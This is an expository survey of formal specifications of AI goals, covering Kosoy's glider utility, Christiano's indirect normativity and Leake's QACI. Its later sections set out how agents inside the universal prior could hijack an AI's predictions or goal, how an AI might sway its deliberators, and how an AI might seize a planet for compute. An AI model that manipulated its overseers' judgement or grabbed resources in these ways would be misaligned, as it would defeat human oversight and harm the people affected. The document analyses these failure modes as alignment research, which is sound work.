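value of a policy = E(E(U) | the agent follows that policy)

The inner expectation averages U over all sequences, weighted by the prior. The outer expectation averages over the agent's logical uncertainty about how the programs run. As with Dai's agent, programs the agent cannot affect make no difference to the comparison.

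A commenter asked how this function could recognise a Game of Life running on his computer. Kosoy answered with two programs. P outputs a description of our universe, and h extracts the game's cell values from it in the format that f requires. Combined, they form one program that outputs a sequence full of cells that obey the rules. Kosoy thinks h would be quite short, because the physical universe apparently encodes the cell values in a natural way. The agent lives in the universe that P describes, so it can influence the game and has a reason to fill it with gliders.

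Kosoy's answer assumes that short reading programs exist, which Slepnev's critic and another participant both doubted. The other participant argued that the universal prior would favour bare models of physics over explanations that also describe the objects at higher levels, and that an exact match would be a strange coincidence because a cosmic ray can flip a cell. The formula can tolerate such errors, since one flipped cell loses only a few points. But the length of h still matters, because it determines how much the agent cares about each game. Suppose P is 1,000 bits long, and it takes 200 bits to read the game on one computer and 210 bits to read an identical game on another. The weights are 2⁻¹²⁰⁰ and 2⁻¹²¹⁰, so a glider in the first game is worth 1,024 times as much as a glider in the second.

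Kosoy defended this kind of weighting by arguing that, without some penalty for distant places, Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from random fluctuations, would dominate the total. Dai agreed that there should be a penalty but asked why it should be this one. He doubted that, in a universe that lasts forever, he should care much more about moments whose dates have short descriptions than about other moments equally far away. He suggested that the universal prior might only limit how much a finite being can care about each part of the multiverse. He also asked why the agent should care only about a program's output. A program that prints the distant future of a universe has to compute everything before it, but the formula doesn't count gliders in the states that are computed and not printed.

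The same weighting weakens the discount. With β = 0.9, a glider at step 1,000,000 has a discount factor of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁵⁸. But another program can run the same universe, drop the first million steps and print the rest, so the distant glider appears near the beginning of its output. If the instruction to drop them takes 30 bits, the glider has about a billionth of the weight of one at the start. Kosoy concludes that an agent whose utility function gives the distant future almost no importance would still care a lot about it.

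### Changing the encoding

The choice of f looks arbitrary, and Kosoy illustrates this with three encodings. The first reads 1 as live and 0 as dead, so the bits 1101 stand for live, live, dead, live. The second does the reverse, so the same bits stand for dead, dead, live, dead. The third makes a cell live if the number of 1s up to and including that cell is odd, which gives live, dead, dead, live.

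She claims that the choice of encoding has only a limited effect. If a program prints a history in one encoding, adding a K-bit translator gives a program that prints the same history in another. The history's weight in the second encoding is at least 2⁻ᴷ times its weight in the first. The same argument works in reverse, so changing the encoding multiplies or divides any history's weight by at most about 2ᴷ. Swapping 0 and 1 might take 20 bits, which gives a factor of about a million.

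A commenter pointed out that such factors are large. They matter little in prediction, because a predictor that starts with a weight 2ᴷ times too small makes at most about K extra errors before the evidence corrects the weight. Here, however, the factor affects what the agent cares about, which evidence does not correct.

The same commenter then described a contrived encoding that could control the agent. Suppose someone wants the agent to take a silly action a(s) whenever it observes s. For almost any observation, the silly action produces the most gliders in infinitely many possible worlds. The encoding assigns high-probability bit sequences to these worlds and low-probability sequences to worlds where other actions are better. The agent then takes the silly action, although its preference for gliders is unchanged. The encoding need not be much longer than the rule a.

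Kosoy first replied that an encoding cannot create or destroy information, so some programs produce gliders in every encoding. That does not answer the later version of the objection, which changes only the weights. She accepted that the probabilities of histories depend on f, but said they depend just as much on which universal computer defines the prior. An encoding that made the agent behave in a silly way would have to be about as complex as a universal computer that did the same.

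Her reply shows that the encoding adds no new kind of arbitrariness, but the existing arbitrariness may still be harmful. Kosoy suggested elsewhere in the discussion that only the product of the prior and the utility function has meaning, so changing the computer amounts to changing the goal. If so, f is part of the goal too, and designers have to choose it with the same care. Two simple and natural encodings probably lead to similar behaviour, because the translator between them is short, but someone who can choose any encoding can choose the behaviour.

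Kosoy's follow-up, *The Role of Physics in UDT* (2015), considers an agent that has discovered a theory of physics. Replacing the universal prior with the theory's probabilities fails if the theory and the utility function encode histories differently, because the theory's histories would then be only noise in the utility function's encoding. Kosoy therefore adds a set of short re-encoding programs. The agent applies each one to the theory's histories, evaluates the result, and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. If the theory and the goal both concern the Game of Life, the program that translates between their encodings has the largest effect on the agent's choice.

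This solves de Blanc's problem for two models that differ by a short translation, without requiring the agent to search for a single best map. But it is an approximation, and Kosoy does not prove how good it is. It also assumes that the agent's estimates under logical uncertainty stay consistent under operations that take little compute. For example, if the agent has an estimate for some hard-to-compute constant, its estimate for twice that constant should be about twice as large. She left the connection between a physical theory and the everyday world to later work.

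### Why the utility must have a bound

Kosoy requires U to be bounded, meaning that every universe's score lies between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Without this condition, the expected utility is usually undefined. De Blanc had already proved a similar result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007).

In his setting, the environment is an unknown function that takes a number and returns a number. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits its data, and a single program can compute a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities. Suppose utility is the number the environment returns, such as a number of paperclips.

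1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs returns on the input the agent is considering.
2. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If a computable function F were always larger than B, we could write a program that knows its own number p and returns F(p). B(p) would then be at least F(p), which is a contradiction.
3. For each n, take the program that returns B(n) and adjust it so that it also agrees with the agent's data. A program can compute a lower limit for the probability of the adjusted hypothesis.
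4. One divided by that limit is also computable, so B(n) exceeds it infinitely often. In each of these cases, the hypothesis's probability times its utility is at least 1.

The expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so it has no finite value. De Blanc shows that the same holds for any unbounded computable utility function. A bounded utility function always has a finite expectation.

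This is an extreme form of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an enormous reward and the agent pays because the reward's size outweighs its tiny probability. With a universal prior, the problem arises even without a stranger, because the agent's own hypotheses include rewards that grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

Designers can avoid this problem in several ways. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc notes that his theorem does not apply if the agent considers a smaller set of hypotheses or if its utility does not depend on its perceptions. An uncomputable utility function can also work. If the utility of a perception sequence equals its Kolmogorov complexity, utility is unbounded but every policy has a finite expected utility. De Blanc calls a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest approach.

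A commenter on Kosoy's proposal doubted that the utility of a person who lived forever would be bounded. Kosoy replied that a bounded function can still give an extra reward for living forever. For example, T years of life might be worth 1 − e^(−T/τ), where τ is a constant, and endless life might be worth 2. With τ = 100, a century is worth 0.63 and a thousand years is worth 0.99995, so endless life is worth about twice as much as a very long finite life. The commenter liked this idea, but thought that Pascal's mugging might instead be a reason to give up numerical utilities.

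A bound does not settle how to value programs that stop producing output. Some random programs print a million bits and then run forever without printing more, and no algorithm can remove them all from the prior. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies this problem for AIXI with general utility functions. In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The first gives 1 point, and the second gives 2 points but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before it gives any. Points are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. If ending the interaction counts as getting no more points, always taking the first action is worth 1 and always taking the second is worth 2/3. If the agent instead ignores hypotheses that have stopped producing output and rescales the probabilities of the rest, always taking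 the second action is worth 2.

The glider maximiser faces the same choice. If a universe that stops scores zero from then on, it is better than one that continues as noise and collects penalties forever. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the probability missing from such a prior tends to match a real chance of death. They propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next.

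### The procrastination paradox

Even a bounded utility function can lead an agent to wait forever. Kosoy imagines a universe with a single button. The agent gets a utility of 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. It can always put off pressing without losing anything, since it will have another chance. If it keeps reasoning this way, it never presses the button and gets 0.

Kosoy attributes the problem to a discontinuity in the utility function. She writes each history as a sequence of bits, with a 1 at every step when the agent presses the button. Two histories are close if they agree for many steps from the start. The histories where the agent presses only at step 1, only at step 2, only at step 3 and so on therefore converge to the history of all zeros, where the agent never presses. Each of these histories has utility 1, but their limit has utility 0.

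Her condition rules this out by requiring the limit of any series of histories to be worth at least as much as the values that the series approaches. Mathematicians call a value function that meets this condition upper semicontinuous. The button goal fails the condition, but a goal that gives 0.9ᵗ for a first press at step t satisfies it, because the value of a late press shrinks to 0. An agent with this goal presses at once. On the space of bit sequences, every function that meets the condition has a best history.

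Kosoy states that her condition also resolves the version of the paradox in Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013), but she omits the proof. Yudkowsky's note is about trust between agents and discusses an infinite series of formal theories, each of which proves that the next one is sound. A theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong shows that such theories have only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. If each AI in a series uses one of these theories and leaves the button to its successor, "someone presses the button at some time" can be true in such a model because the time is one of these extra numbers, which no clock ever reaches.

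The formal theories let every AI trust the next, which designers want from a system that will build its own successors. A participant in *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* noted that two other candidate methods for such trust also fail when a button is involved. She thought good behaviour could probably be proved for continuous utility functions. But she asked whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could ever be almost as good as one that lasts indefinitely. Under a continuous utility function, it must be, provided it lasts long enough.

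Kosoy's condition is weaker than continuity, and it allows the answer no. Under it, the value can rise at the limit but not fall, as in her example of endless life. The condition excludes the goal that something should happen eventually, however late. People seem to have such goals, for example that someone should cure a disease one day. A designer who accepts the condition has to let the value of a cure shrink towards the value of no cure the later it comes, or give up the idea that never finding one is worse.

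The condition also does not guarantee that an agent can compute its best policy. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists for their version of AIXI if the utility function is continuous. They note that goals about the infinite future often have no best policy. For example, if pressing a button at step n is worth 1 − 1/n and never pressing it is worth 0, pressing it one step later is always better. Kosoy's condition also rules out this goal.

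### Inferring goals from the patterns themselves

Kosoy's designers have to define gliders before the agent can maximise them. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models*, starts from a universe whose laws are known and asks what the things in it want. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economists usually state it for agents and utility functions that are already given. A cellular automaton such as the Game of Life contains only cells, so a formal version has to specify which groups of cells are agents and what they prefer.

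Oesterheld treats every finite pattern of cells as a possible agent. He asks what goal someone might have had in choosing this pattern, and answers with Bayes' theorem:

P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is a pattern at a certain time, and u is a utility function over whole histories. P(u) is the prior probability of u, which is higher for simpler functions. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick s. A pattern that serves u unusually well is therefore evidence for u. If most patterns serve u equally well, as when u rewards an increase in disorder, finding one of them is hardly any evidence for u.

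Suppose only two goals are possible, "many gliders" with probability 0.2 and "don't care" with probability 0.8. A chooser who doesn't care picks our pattern with probability 1 in 10,000. If a chooser who wants gliders picks it with probability 1 in 100, the probability of "many gliders" given our pattern rises to 0.002 / 0.00208, or 96%. If that chooser also picks it with probability 1 in 10,000, the probability of "many gliders" stays at 20%.

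The welfare of a pattern is the average of all utility functions, weighted by these probabilities. The total value of a history h is the sum of this welfare over all times and all patterns:

Σ P(u | s) × u(h), over all times, all patterns s and all utility functions u

Oesterheld doesn't need to define life or consciousness, because a meaningless pattern should get a high probability only for "don't care" and so should not affect any comparison between histories.

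The sum counts a creature made of many cells along with an enormous number of its parts, since even ten cells contain 1,023 non-empty patterns. The sum may also diverge or depend on the order of its terms. Doubling a utility function doubles its influence on the total without changing the preferences it represents, a problem Oesterheld sets aside. He accepts that simple patterns with trivial preferences might dominate the result, and that this is hard to check because the sum is uncomputable. Applying the sum to our universe would require complete information about every particle, and defining P(s | u) seems to require a finished theory of rational choice.

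### From gliders to people

Oesterheld suggests that a formalisation like his could in theory serve as the specification for an AI. Such an AI would satisfy preferences without anyone having to describe a person, but it would give people no special status among the patterns that appear to have preferences. Someone who wants an AI to serve people in particular would still have to define what a person is.

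Kosoy suggests that people's preferences mostly concern humans, their emotions and their interactions, and that these concepts come from an "innate" model of reality, which people inherit or acquire in early childhood. A utility function that describes human preferences would then resemble the one for gliders, with the innate model in place of the Game of Life. The agent would care about anything that a short program can translate into this model, including biological humans and computer emulations of their brains. Kosoy compares this to Greg Egan's dust theory, in which a mind exists wherever scattered events can be interpreted as one.

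Her suggestion explains where human concepts might enter the formula but does not supply those concepts. The rules of the Game of Life can be stated in three sentences, and a program can check whether a cell obeys them. Nobody has written down the innate model, and it is unclear what would count as breaking its rules. People also disagree about cases that their early concepts did not have to cover, such as whether an emulated brain is a person. Kosoy's formula would settle these questions according to the length of a translation program.

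The formula might also count poor substitutes as people. If the innate model describes people mainly by their faces, voices and behaviour, a short program could translate a detailed animation of a happy crowd into it. An agent that found animations easier to produce than happy people would then produce animations, much as the paperclip agent taped a photograph over its camera. To prevent this, the model would have to include whatever distinguishes a person from an animation. Even among real people, the agent would care 1,024 times as much about one person as about another whose description takes 10 more bits to locate.

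The commenter who objected to contrived encodings suggested another way to find familiar objects in an unfamiliar universe. Designers would give a predictor access to a program that simulates the Game of Life. If the universe contains such a game, the predictor can describe the data more briefly by using the program, and designers could locate the game by examining how the predictor uses it. But a predictor loses little by including its own simulator instead, and the commenter admitted that the suggested remedies had serious flaws. To find people, the designers would again have to write the innate model first.

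People make some of these translations without a formula. For example, they still want tables after learning that tables are mostly empty space. De Blanc proposed studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes, because an AI that serves those values may have to do the same.

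## Christiano's utility function defined by a hypothetical deliberation

Kosoy's formula requires someone to write down the model that human concepts come from. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed leaving such work to an imaginary person with almost unlimited time. The AI's goal refers to whatever this person eventually decides, so the designers only have to define the person, their surroundings and how to read off the result. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity, which the wiki entry *Indirect normativity* describes as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

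In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) made the approach mathematically precise. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, nobody had previously written down an exact goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible results. He did not consider the approach an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought the precision was useful in itself because it lets critics say which step fails.

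### From recorded data to a number

The definition starts with data about one person, such as brain scans and a record of how they respond to what they see and hear. The designers condition the universal prior on this record. In other words, they discard every program that does not reproduce the record, and use the remaining programs to predict what the person would do next. If x is the record and y is a possible continuation, then

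P(y | x) = M(xy) / M(x)

where M(x) is the probability that a random program's output begins with x. If three quarters of the remaining weight belongs to programs that continue with "yes", the modelled person says yes with a probability of 3/4. As in Slepnev's proposal about the probability of a string, the prior is part of the goal.

The next part of the definition is an environment, a program that supplies the modelled person's experiences and carries out their actions. Since nobody has to build it, it can include a computer far too large to fit in the physical universe. The person can think for centuries, run emulations of colleagues, or design improved versions of themselves.

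Finally, the definition needs an output. The person could write down a utility function for the AI to adopt, but the process can also return a single number, which the AI then tries to make as large as possible. In simplified form:

```
def U():
    person = fit(brain_data)
    scoring_program = deliberate(person, environment)
    return run(scoring_program)
```

U() takes no input, but the AI can control its value in Nesov's sense if the scoring program simulates universes that contain the AI and scores what happens in them. The AI's choices then affect the result of the last line of U().

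One reader worried that the AI could influence which scoring program the deliberators choose. If they simulate the AI or predict what it will do, it could act so as to make them choose a program that is easy to satisfy. Another participant answered that the deliberation should take no input from the AI and should not run it or any other dangerous AI. But the deliberators may want to know how the AI would respond to different goals before they choose one. They would then have to predict its responses without letting its choices influence theirs, which they might learn to do safely after enough study.

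In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano considers a compact definition of U(w) as how good he would judge the world w to be after idealised reflection. An alternative, U′(a), applies the judgement to the AI's action a. The deliberators would then decide how actions and outcomes are related, including how to handle the logical counterfactuals that caused problems for the proof-based agents. Christiano leaves open whether maximising U′ could satisfactorily replace maximising the expected value of U(w), since the latter might be a useful principle for organising the whole system.

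### Acting on a number that nobody can compute

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares Christiano's definition to "let n be the number of primes less than 2^(2¹⁰⁰)". Nobody will ever write out n, which has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, but the prime number theorem gives a good approximation of it, since roughly one in every 9 × 10²⁹ numbers in that range is prime. The AI would treat U() in the same way, estimating how its actions change the result without ever running the deliberation.

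At first the AI would know very little about what the deliberators favour. Suppose it thinks they are equally likely to favour future A or future B, and that the favoured future scores 1 and the other scores 0. If it builds A immediately, its expected score is 0.5. If it can first find out which one they favour, and the delay reduces the value by 5%, its expected score is 0.95. It therefore has a reason to avoid irreversible steps and study the question. It could watch people or ask them what they think the person in the definition would conclude.

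The AI also has a reason to acquire computers to help with the study. One reader pointed out that an AI might use up the universe trying to work out its own goal. Suppose that turning the planet into processors avoids the 5% loss, but scores 0 if the deliberators care about the people now living there. Let p be the probability the AI assigns to their caring. Seizing the planet has an expected utility of 1 − p, and the careful course, which accepts the loss, has 0.95, so the AI is careful only if p is greater than 0.05.

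In this example, a crude belief about the deliberation is enough to prevent a disaster. People can guess that a person who reflected for centuries would probably not want everybody dead, and supporters of the proposal hope that an AI as intelligent as people could make the same guess. But the AI has to recognise what the definition describes, which requires inferring that the variable `brain_data`, a long string of bits, came from one of the creatures it observes. One proponent had doubts about whether particular versions of updateless decision theory would support this inference.

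Later decisions need finer estimates, because knowing that the deliberators oppose extinction doesn't help predict which of two kinds of flourishing civilisation they would choose. A logical inductor might not produce good estimates in time. Errors would also be hard to detect, because designers can't test a prediction against a deliberation that never takes place.

### Whether the data pick out the person

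The definition assumes that the programs that fit the record behave like the person in the new environment, but a shallow imitation might fit the record too. Suppose an accurate model of the person takes 10 billion bits, and a shallow imitation takes 1 billion but gets one response in a hundred wrong. To reproduce the record, the imitation needs a list of corrections. If each correction takes 30 bits, the accurate model becomes the shorter program only after 300 million corrections. That would require a record of 30 billion responses, or about 18 for every waking second of an eighty-year life.

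Brain scans help because they provide far more data per second than observations of behaviour. They do not fully determine which model of the person is correct, since two models can fit all the recorded data and still make different predictions about what the person would do after a century alone with an enormous computer.

*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described a worse problem. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour consists mainly of that description. If the laws of physics take 1,000 bits and the location of the recording takes another 300, a 1,300-bit program reproduces the whole record. This program is much shorter than the 10-billion-bit model of the brain, but it describes a laboratory with a person in it. If it runs past the end of the record, it outputs whatever the equipment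 recorded next, perhaps the silence after someone switched it off, and it has no place to insert the imaginary environment.

The designers could accept only programs that take the person's experiences as an input. This would exclude a program that only simulates the laboratory, but not one that also finds the person in the simulation and changes what they see. Such a program might even be what the designers want, if it finds the right person and makes the right changes.

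The 2011 essay also considers an agent with much greater resources that simulates the experiment. This agent may control the result without the person noticing. Christiano suggests that different measures of complexity or models of computation might solve some of these problems individually, but he sees no ready solution to all of them.

### Whether the deliberation goes well

Even a perfect model of a person might deliberate badly. One reader asked how intelligent the person has to be, since some people would presumably fail however long they had, and how anyone could know that an ordinary intelligent adult is above the threshold. Another reader thought it better for living researchers to solve the problem themselves than to hand it to hypothetical ones. Christiano answers this kind of objection by saying that if a catastrophe may be close, people should concentrate on avoiding it and leave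 the philosophy to someone with more time.

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that some choices in the definition that seem technical are ethical. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, so the designers might leave it out of the model. But people's capacity to suffer, including from hunger, may be part of what makes them care about others. The designers also have to decide how long the deliberation lasts, and according to the essay there is no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about that. If the conclusions depend on these choices, the designers have selected the values without realising it.

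The essay considers one possible answer, that deliberators would eventually recognise and adopt the best values wherever they started. Small choices about the starting point would then not matter. The essay treats this as possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. If the deliberators stop at a slightly wrong utility function, an AI that maximises it may produce a world very different from the best one. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

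There may also be no uniquely correct deliberation to approximate. *On the limits of idealized values* describes problems of circularity and indeterminacy in the view that a person should value what an idealised version of them would value. A person can treat the conclusions of different hypothetical processes as authoritative to different degrees, and the essay gives reasons to doubt that any one process is the privileged standard. Christiano's definition is no less precise as a result, but designers who adopt it are choosing an authority for the AI, and another choice might be just as reasonable.

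A participant in the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's design because it assumes less about the nature of morality than a rival proposal. They also suspected that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and competition for status. A person alone in a virtual room would escape that competition, but a society of emulated colleagues might recreate it, and could decide to freeze its views before it had finished thinking.

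Outside agents could also interfere. *An argument against indirect normativity* reports an objection that Christiano agreed was serious. The post does not explain it because it involves "basilisks", a topic LessWrong banned at the time. A basilisk is an idea that supposedly exposes people to a threat when they think about it. One participant warned that a distant agent could use blackmail to take over any AI whose decision theory is not designed to resist it, whether or not the AI uses indirect normativity. Another replied that the deliberators could notice any danger people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain until they were ready. This reply is reasonable for deliberators who start carefully, but it assumes that they recognise a dangerous line of thought before they follow it.

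### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Christiano returned to the problem of outside control in 2016 with a more general argument, which *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later expanded. "Malign" means that the universal prior's predictions may serve the purposes of agents inside the programs that make up the prior.

1. The prior includes every program, and some short ones, such as the Game of Life, simulate whole universes.
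2. Agents with preferences probably arise in some of these universes.
3. Some of these agents work out that their universe contributes to the universal prior, and that people in other universes use the prior to make important decisions.
4. They arrange part of their own world so that a short program reading it prints the data those people have already seen. The prior therefore gives this program weight as an explanation of the data.
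5. At a moment that matters, they change the output to influence the decision.

Christiano's example is an AI that predicts what a camera will record, in a society that bases economic decisions on the predictions. The correct program has to describe physics and then find this camera in the universe, though nothing in fundamental physics makes the camera special. The agents can instead look for sequences that matter to decision-makers. This could give their program an advantage, as some illustrative lengths show.

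| Part of the program | Reads the camera | Reads the agents' output |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of the universe | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Where to read | 300 bits | 50 bits |
| Which important sequence to take | none | 200 bits |
| Total | 1,300 bits | 1,250 bits |

The second program is 50 bits shorter, so it has 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times the weight. Both programs fit the data so far, so the prediction follows the agents.

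The argument applies directly to Christiano's utility function. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* imagines a person who thinks in a sealed room for a year while a predictor based on the universal prior forecasts what they will write. An agent inside the prior could imitate the person until the final answer and then substitute its own. The person's real answer exposes the substitution when it arrives after a year, but in Christiano's 2012 definition the real answer never arrives. The answer in that definition also determines what a powerful AI will do, which makes it an especially valuable target.

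### The disputed steps

*Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* argues that the agents' programs do not make up most of the prior. It objects to the fourth step because the agents cannot see which part of their world a program reads and have to guess. If they know nothing about it, their guesses cannot be better than the true distribution over reading programs. The chance that they act on the belief that a particular camera feeds the output is then smaller than the chance that it does. In the table, "where to read" might take 150 bits for the agents instead of 50. Their program would be 1,350 bits long, and the camera program would have 2⁵⁰ times its weight.

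A defender of the original argument replied that guessing at random is only one of the agents' options. Agents who choose the best strategy should do at least as well with the same resources, and probably many orders of magnitude better, because they can aim at many outputs at once. They could also choose their targets systematically by simulating a sample of other civilisations, finding the data to which each one applies the universal prior, and concentrating on the cases where changing a prediction is valuable and takes few resources.

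The two sides also disagree about whether the correct program could use the same shortcut. It too could narrow its search to sequences that are important to decision-makers, but it would need extra bits to define "important" and "decision-maker". The agents' program doesn't contain these definitions, because the agents arise by themselves and do the search, but it still has to specify which of their outputs to read. Most of the weight goes to ordinary continuations if the correct program is shorter, and to manipulated ones if the agents' program is. Nobody has measured these lengths, and no general method can, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable.

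Another dispute was about time, because a civilisation may need ages to plan between outputs, while the camera delivers data every second. The program simulating the civilisation's universe can read it at any interval that is easy to compute, so the civilisation can have as long as it needs. That program must also specify when to start reading, but so must the camera program. Since the universal prior ignores running time, neither the interval nor the start time gives the camera program much of an advantage. A prior that penalised slow programs would disfavour long-lived civilisations, but it would also disfavour a program that simulates our own universe from the beginning to reach the camera.

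The second and third steps require agents that care about what happens in other universes. Wyeth expects such agents to lose out to rivals with narrower interests. If this also holds in simple universes, fewer civilisations there would spend resources on influencing the prior. But the argument may need only one short program that contains a determined civilisation.

Another reply is that the manipulators exist but the AI could ignore them by acting as if it were outside any simulation. Copies inside a simulation might then pursue a corrupted goal, but a copy in the real universe would find the correct one. This could work for an AI whose goal is well defined and whose only problem is a manipulated belief about where it is. But Christiano's 2012 definition uses the universal prior in the goal itself. If manipulators dominate the programs that fit the brain data, U() is the number they chose,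 and even an AI with sound beliefs would work to increase it.

For the same reason, it does little to reduce the problem that no computer can calculate the universal prior. A practical predictor uses an approximation, which may not contain any simulated civilisations, but a definition that never has to be run refers to the exact prior, with all of its programs. To keep Christiano's scheme, designers would therefore have to specify the person in some other way or show that the manipulators' share of the weight is small.

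## Leake's goal built on a question and its answer

The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake specifies the person through a file on their computer instead of a record of their brain. Leake worked on the idea in 2022 and 2023 and founded Orthogonal, a non-profit research organisation in Europe, to pursue it. The proposal is called question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), after the time between a question that nobody actually asks and the answer a person would have given.

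### A goal for any amount of capability

Leake, writing as carado, set out the plan in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (2023). Researchers first write a formal goal that leads to good results when an AI pursues it. The goal is a mathematical expression, with no words for the AI to interpret. The researchers then design an AI that takes such a goal as input and acts on it. QACI is Orthogonal's best candidate for the goal.

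Designers could instead look inside a trained AI for its own concept of, say, human welfare, and make that concept the goal. Orthogonal rejects this because an ontological crisis could break such a goal, and the goal may not carry over when the AI improves itself. It might therefore work only up to a certain level of capability, whereas Orthogonal wants a goal that works from a certain level upwards. Orthogonal judges a goal by whether a reasoner with unlimited computing power would choose desirable actions if it had that goal. A real AI then has to approximate those choices well enough.

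Commenters doubted that mathematics could do this. One pointed out that people still disagree about the foundations of mathematics, so an AI's understanding of a formal goal could drift too. This matters less for a goal defined by what programs output, since rival foundations mostly agree about those outputs. Another commenter said that moral judgement depends on recognising fuzzy features, which no simple formula captures. That objection would be decisive against a formula that describes morality, but QACI's formula describes only where to find a person.

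### The file and the interval

The designers carry out the following steps in the real world before they switch on the AI.

1. They save a large block of data, μ₁, which might include a copy of Wikipedia and the AI's source code.
2. A computer generates a large random file, q, and somebody reads it immediately.
3. If the file contains a readable question, the person spends about a week on it and stores an answer. If it looks random, there is nothing to answer.
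4. The designers save a second block, μ₂, with newer content, and launch the AI.

The real file q is random, so it contains no question. The AI's goal depends on what the person would have stored if q had contained one.

An AI that questioned a living person could manipulate the answers, but in Leake's proposal the interval ends before the AI starts. Leake's idea of serving the user as they were before the AI's launch comes from PreDCA, a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy.

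### The formulas

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson have to express "the file" without mentioning computers or discs. They write α for a universe's initial state together with the rules that run it forward, and ω for a world-state, a complete description of that universe at one moment.

To find a block b, a program f splits ω into b and everything else, which they call τ. A second program, g, puts a world-state back together from τ and any block b′ of the same length. When f reads the new state, it must recover b′ and τ. The function that inserts a block, γ(b′) = g(b′, τ), is a location of b. In simplified notation, its weight is

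Loc(γ) = Σ K(f, g) × δ(ω) × average over b′ of [S(ω, γ(b′)) / (R(f) + R(g))]

The sum covers every f, g and ω that produce γ, and the other symbols are as follows.

- K(f, g) is larger for simpler pairs of programs, and counts information that the two share only once.
- δ(ω) is the weight of ω in the part of the universe under search, such as the future of some earlier state. For each f and g, the sum includes only the matching states with the largest δ, which should be the closest in time.
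- S(ω, γ(b′)) measures how much of their past the original and altered states have in common.
- R(f) and R(g) are the numbers of steps the programs take.

A program f that contained the whole block as a constant would match almost anywhere. But the files are so large that such a program would be extremely complex, and K would give it almost no weight.

The next formula gives the weight of an answer π to a new question q′:

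QACI(q′)(π) = Σ Loc(γᵣ), over all locations γᵣ of the block Sign(π, q′) in the futures of γ_q(q′)

Here γ_q is a location of the real file, so γ_q(q′) is the world as it would have been with q′ in the file. Sign(π, q′) is the answer with the signature H(π, q′) in front. H is a hash function, which turns any input into a string of fixed length that nobody can predict without computing it. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes.

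Leake explains in a companion dialogue that, without the signature, the formula would pick out whichever answers are easiest to find. The word "yes" occurs all over the universe, but a string that begins with the right signature almost certainly comes from somebody who computed H for this question and this answer.

The answer must be a piece of mathematics that evaluates to a scoring function u, which gives each possible action a score between 0 and 1. The AI's goal is then to find an action a with a high value of

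Score(a) = Σ W × Σ P(u) × u(a)

W is the weight of one complete hypothesis, which consists of a universe α, locations for μ₁, q and μ₂ in the right order, and some shared information about how to read data from that universe. P(u) is the share of that hypothesis's answers that evaluate to u. Because the shares always add up to 1, a hypothesis counts just as much if its answer is hard to find. The AI returns one action, which might be a Linux command, and stops. Leake expects the action to build and launch a better AI.

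### One query through the formulas

For example, a universe might have states seven bits long, with the file in the first three bits. If the actual state is 1010110, then q is 101.

1. The program f splits the state into the block 101 and the rest, τ = 0110.
2. Let 000 be the code for "return a good scoring of actions". The program g joins 000 to τ, which gives the altered state 0000110.
3. The universe runs forward from this state. The person reads the question, works on it for a week and stores a signed answer. (A seven-bit universe has no room for a person, so the real states must be far larger.)
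4. The formula searches these futures for signed answers. Suppose it finds answer A with a total weight of 0.006 and answer B with 0.002. Their shares are 3/4 and 1/4.
5. Suppose A scores two actions 0.9 and 0.2, and B scores them 0.1 and 0.6. The first action gets 3/4 × 0.9 + 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the second gets 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.6 = 0.3. The AI should return the first.

A week is a short time to decide what an AI should do, but the answer can contain calls to QACI with further questions. The person can write down their progress and pass the notes to another copy of themselves, who starts from the same moment with a new week. A chain of 5,200 queries gives about a hundred years of thought. An answer can also include a calculation of any size, since the definition only refers to its result.

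If one query in a hundred returns something useless and the next person can't recover, a chain of 5,200 queries has almost no chance of succeeding. Leake proposes running several queries side by side at each stage and letting the next stage compare them. With three independent copies, all three fail at a given stage one time in a million, and the whole chain has about a 99.5% chance of succeeding. This protects against accidents but not against a mistake that the same person makes every time.

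### Data compared with diamonds

Researchers at Orthogonal were asked to try their method on an easier goal first, such as making as many diamonds as possible. They replied that they consider this harder than alignment. The diamond goal requires a definition of a diamond in terms of physics that still works if the theory changes. QACI only has to locate blocks of data causally connected to a person. If that person wanted diamonds, the same formula would produce a goal about diamonds.

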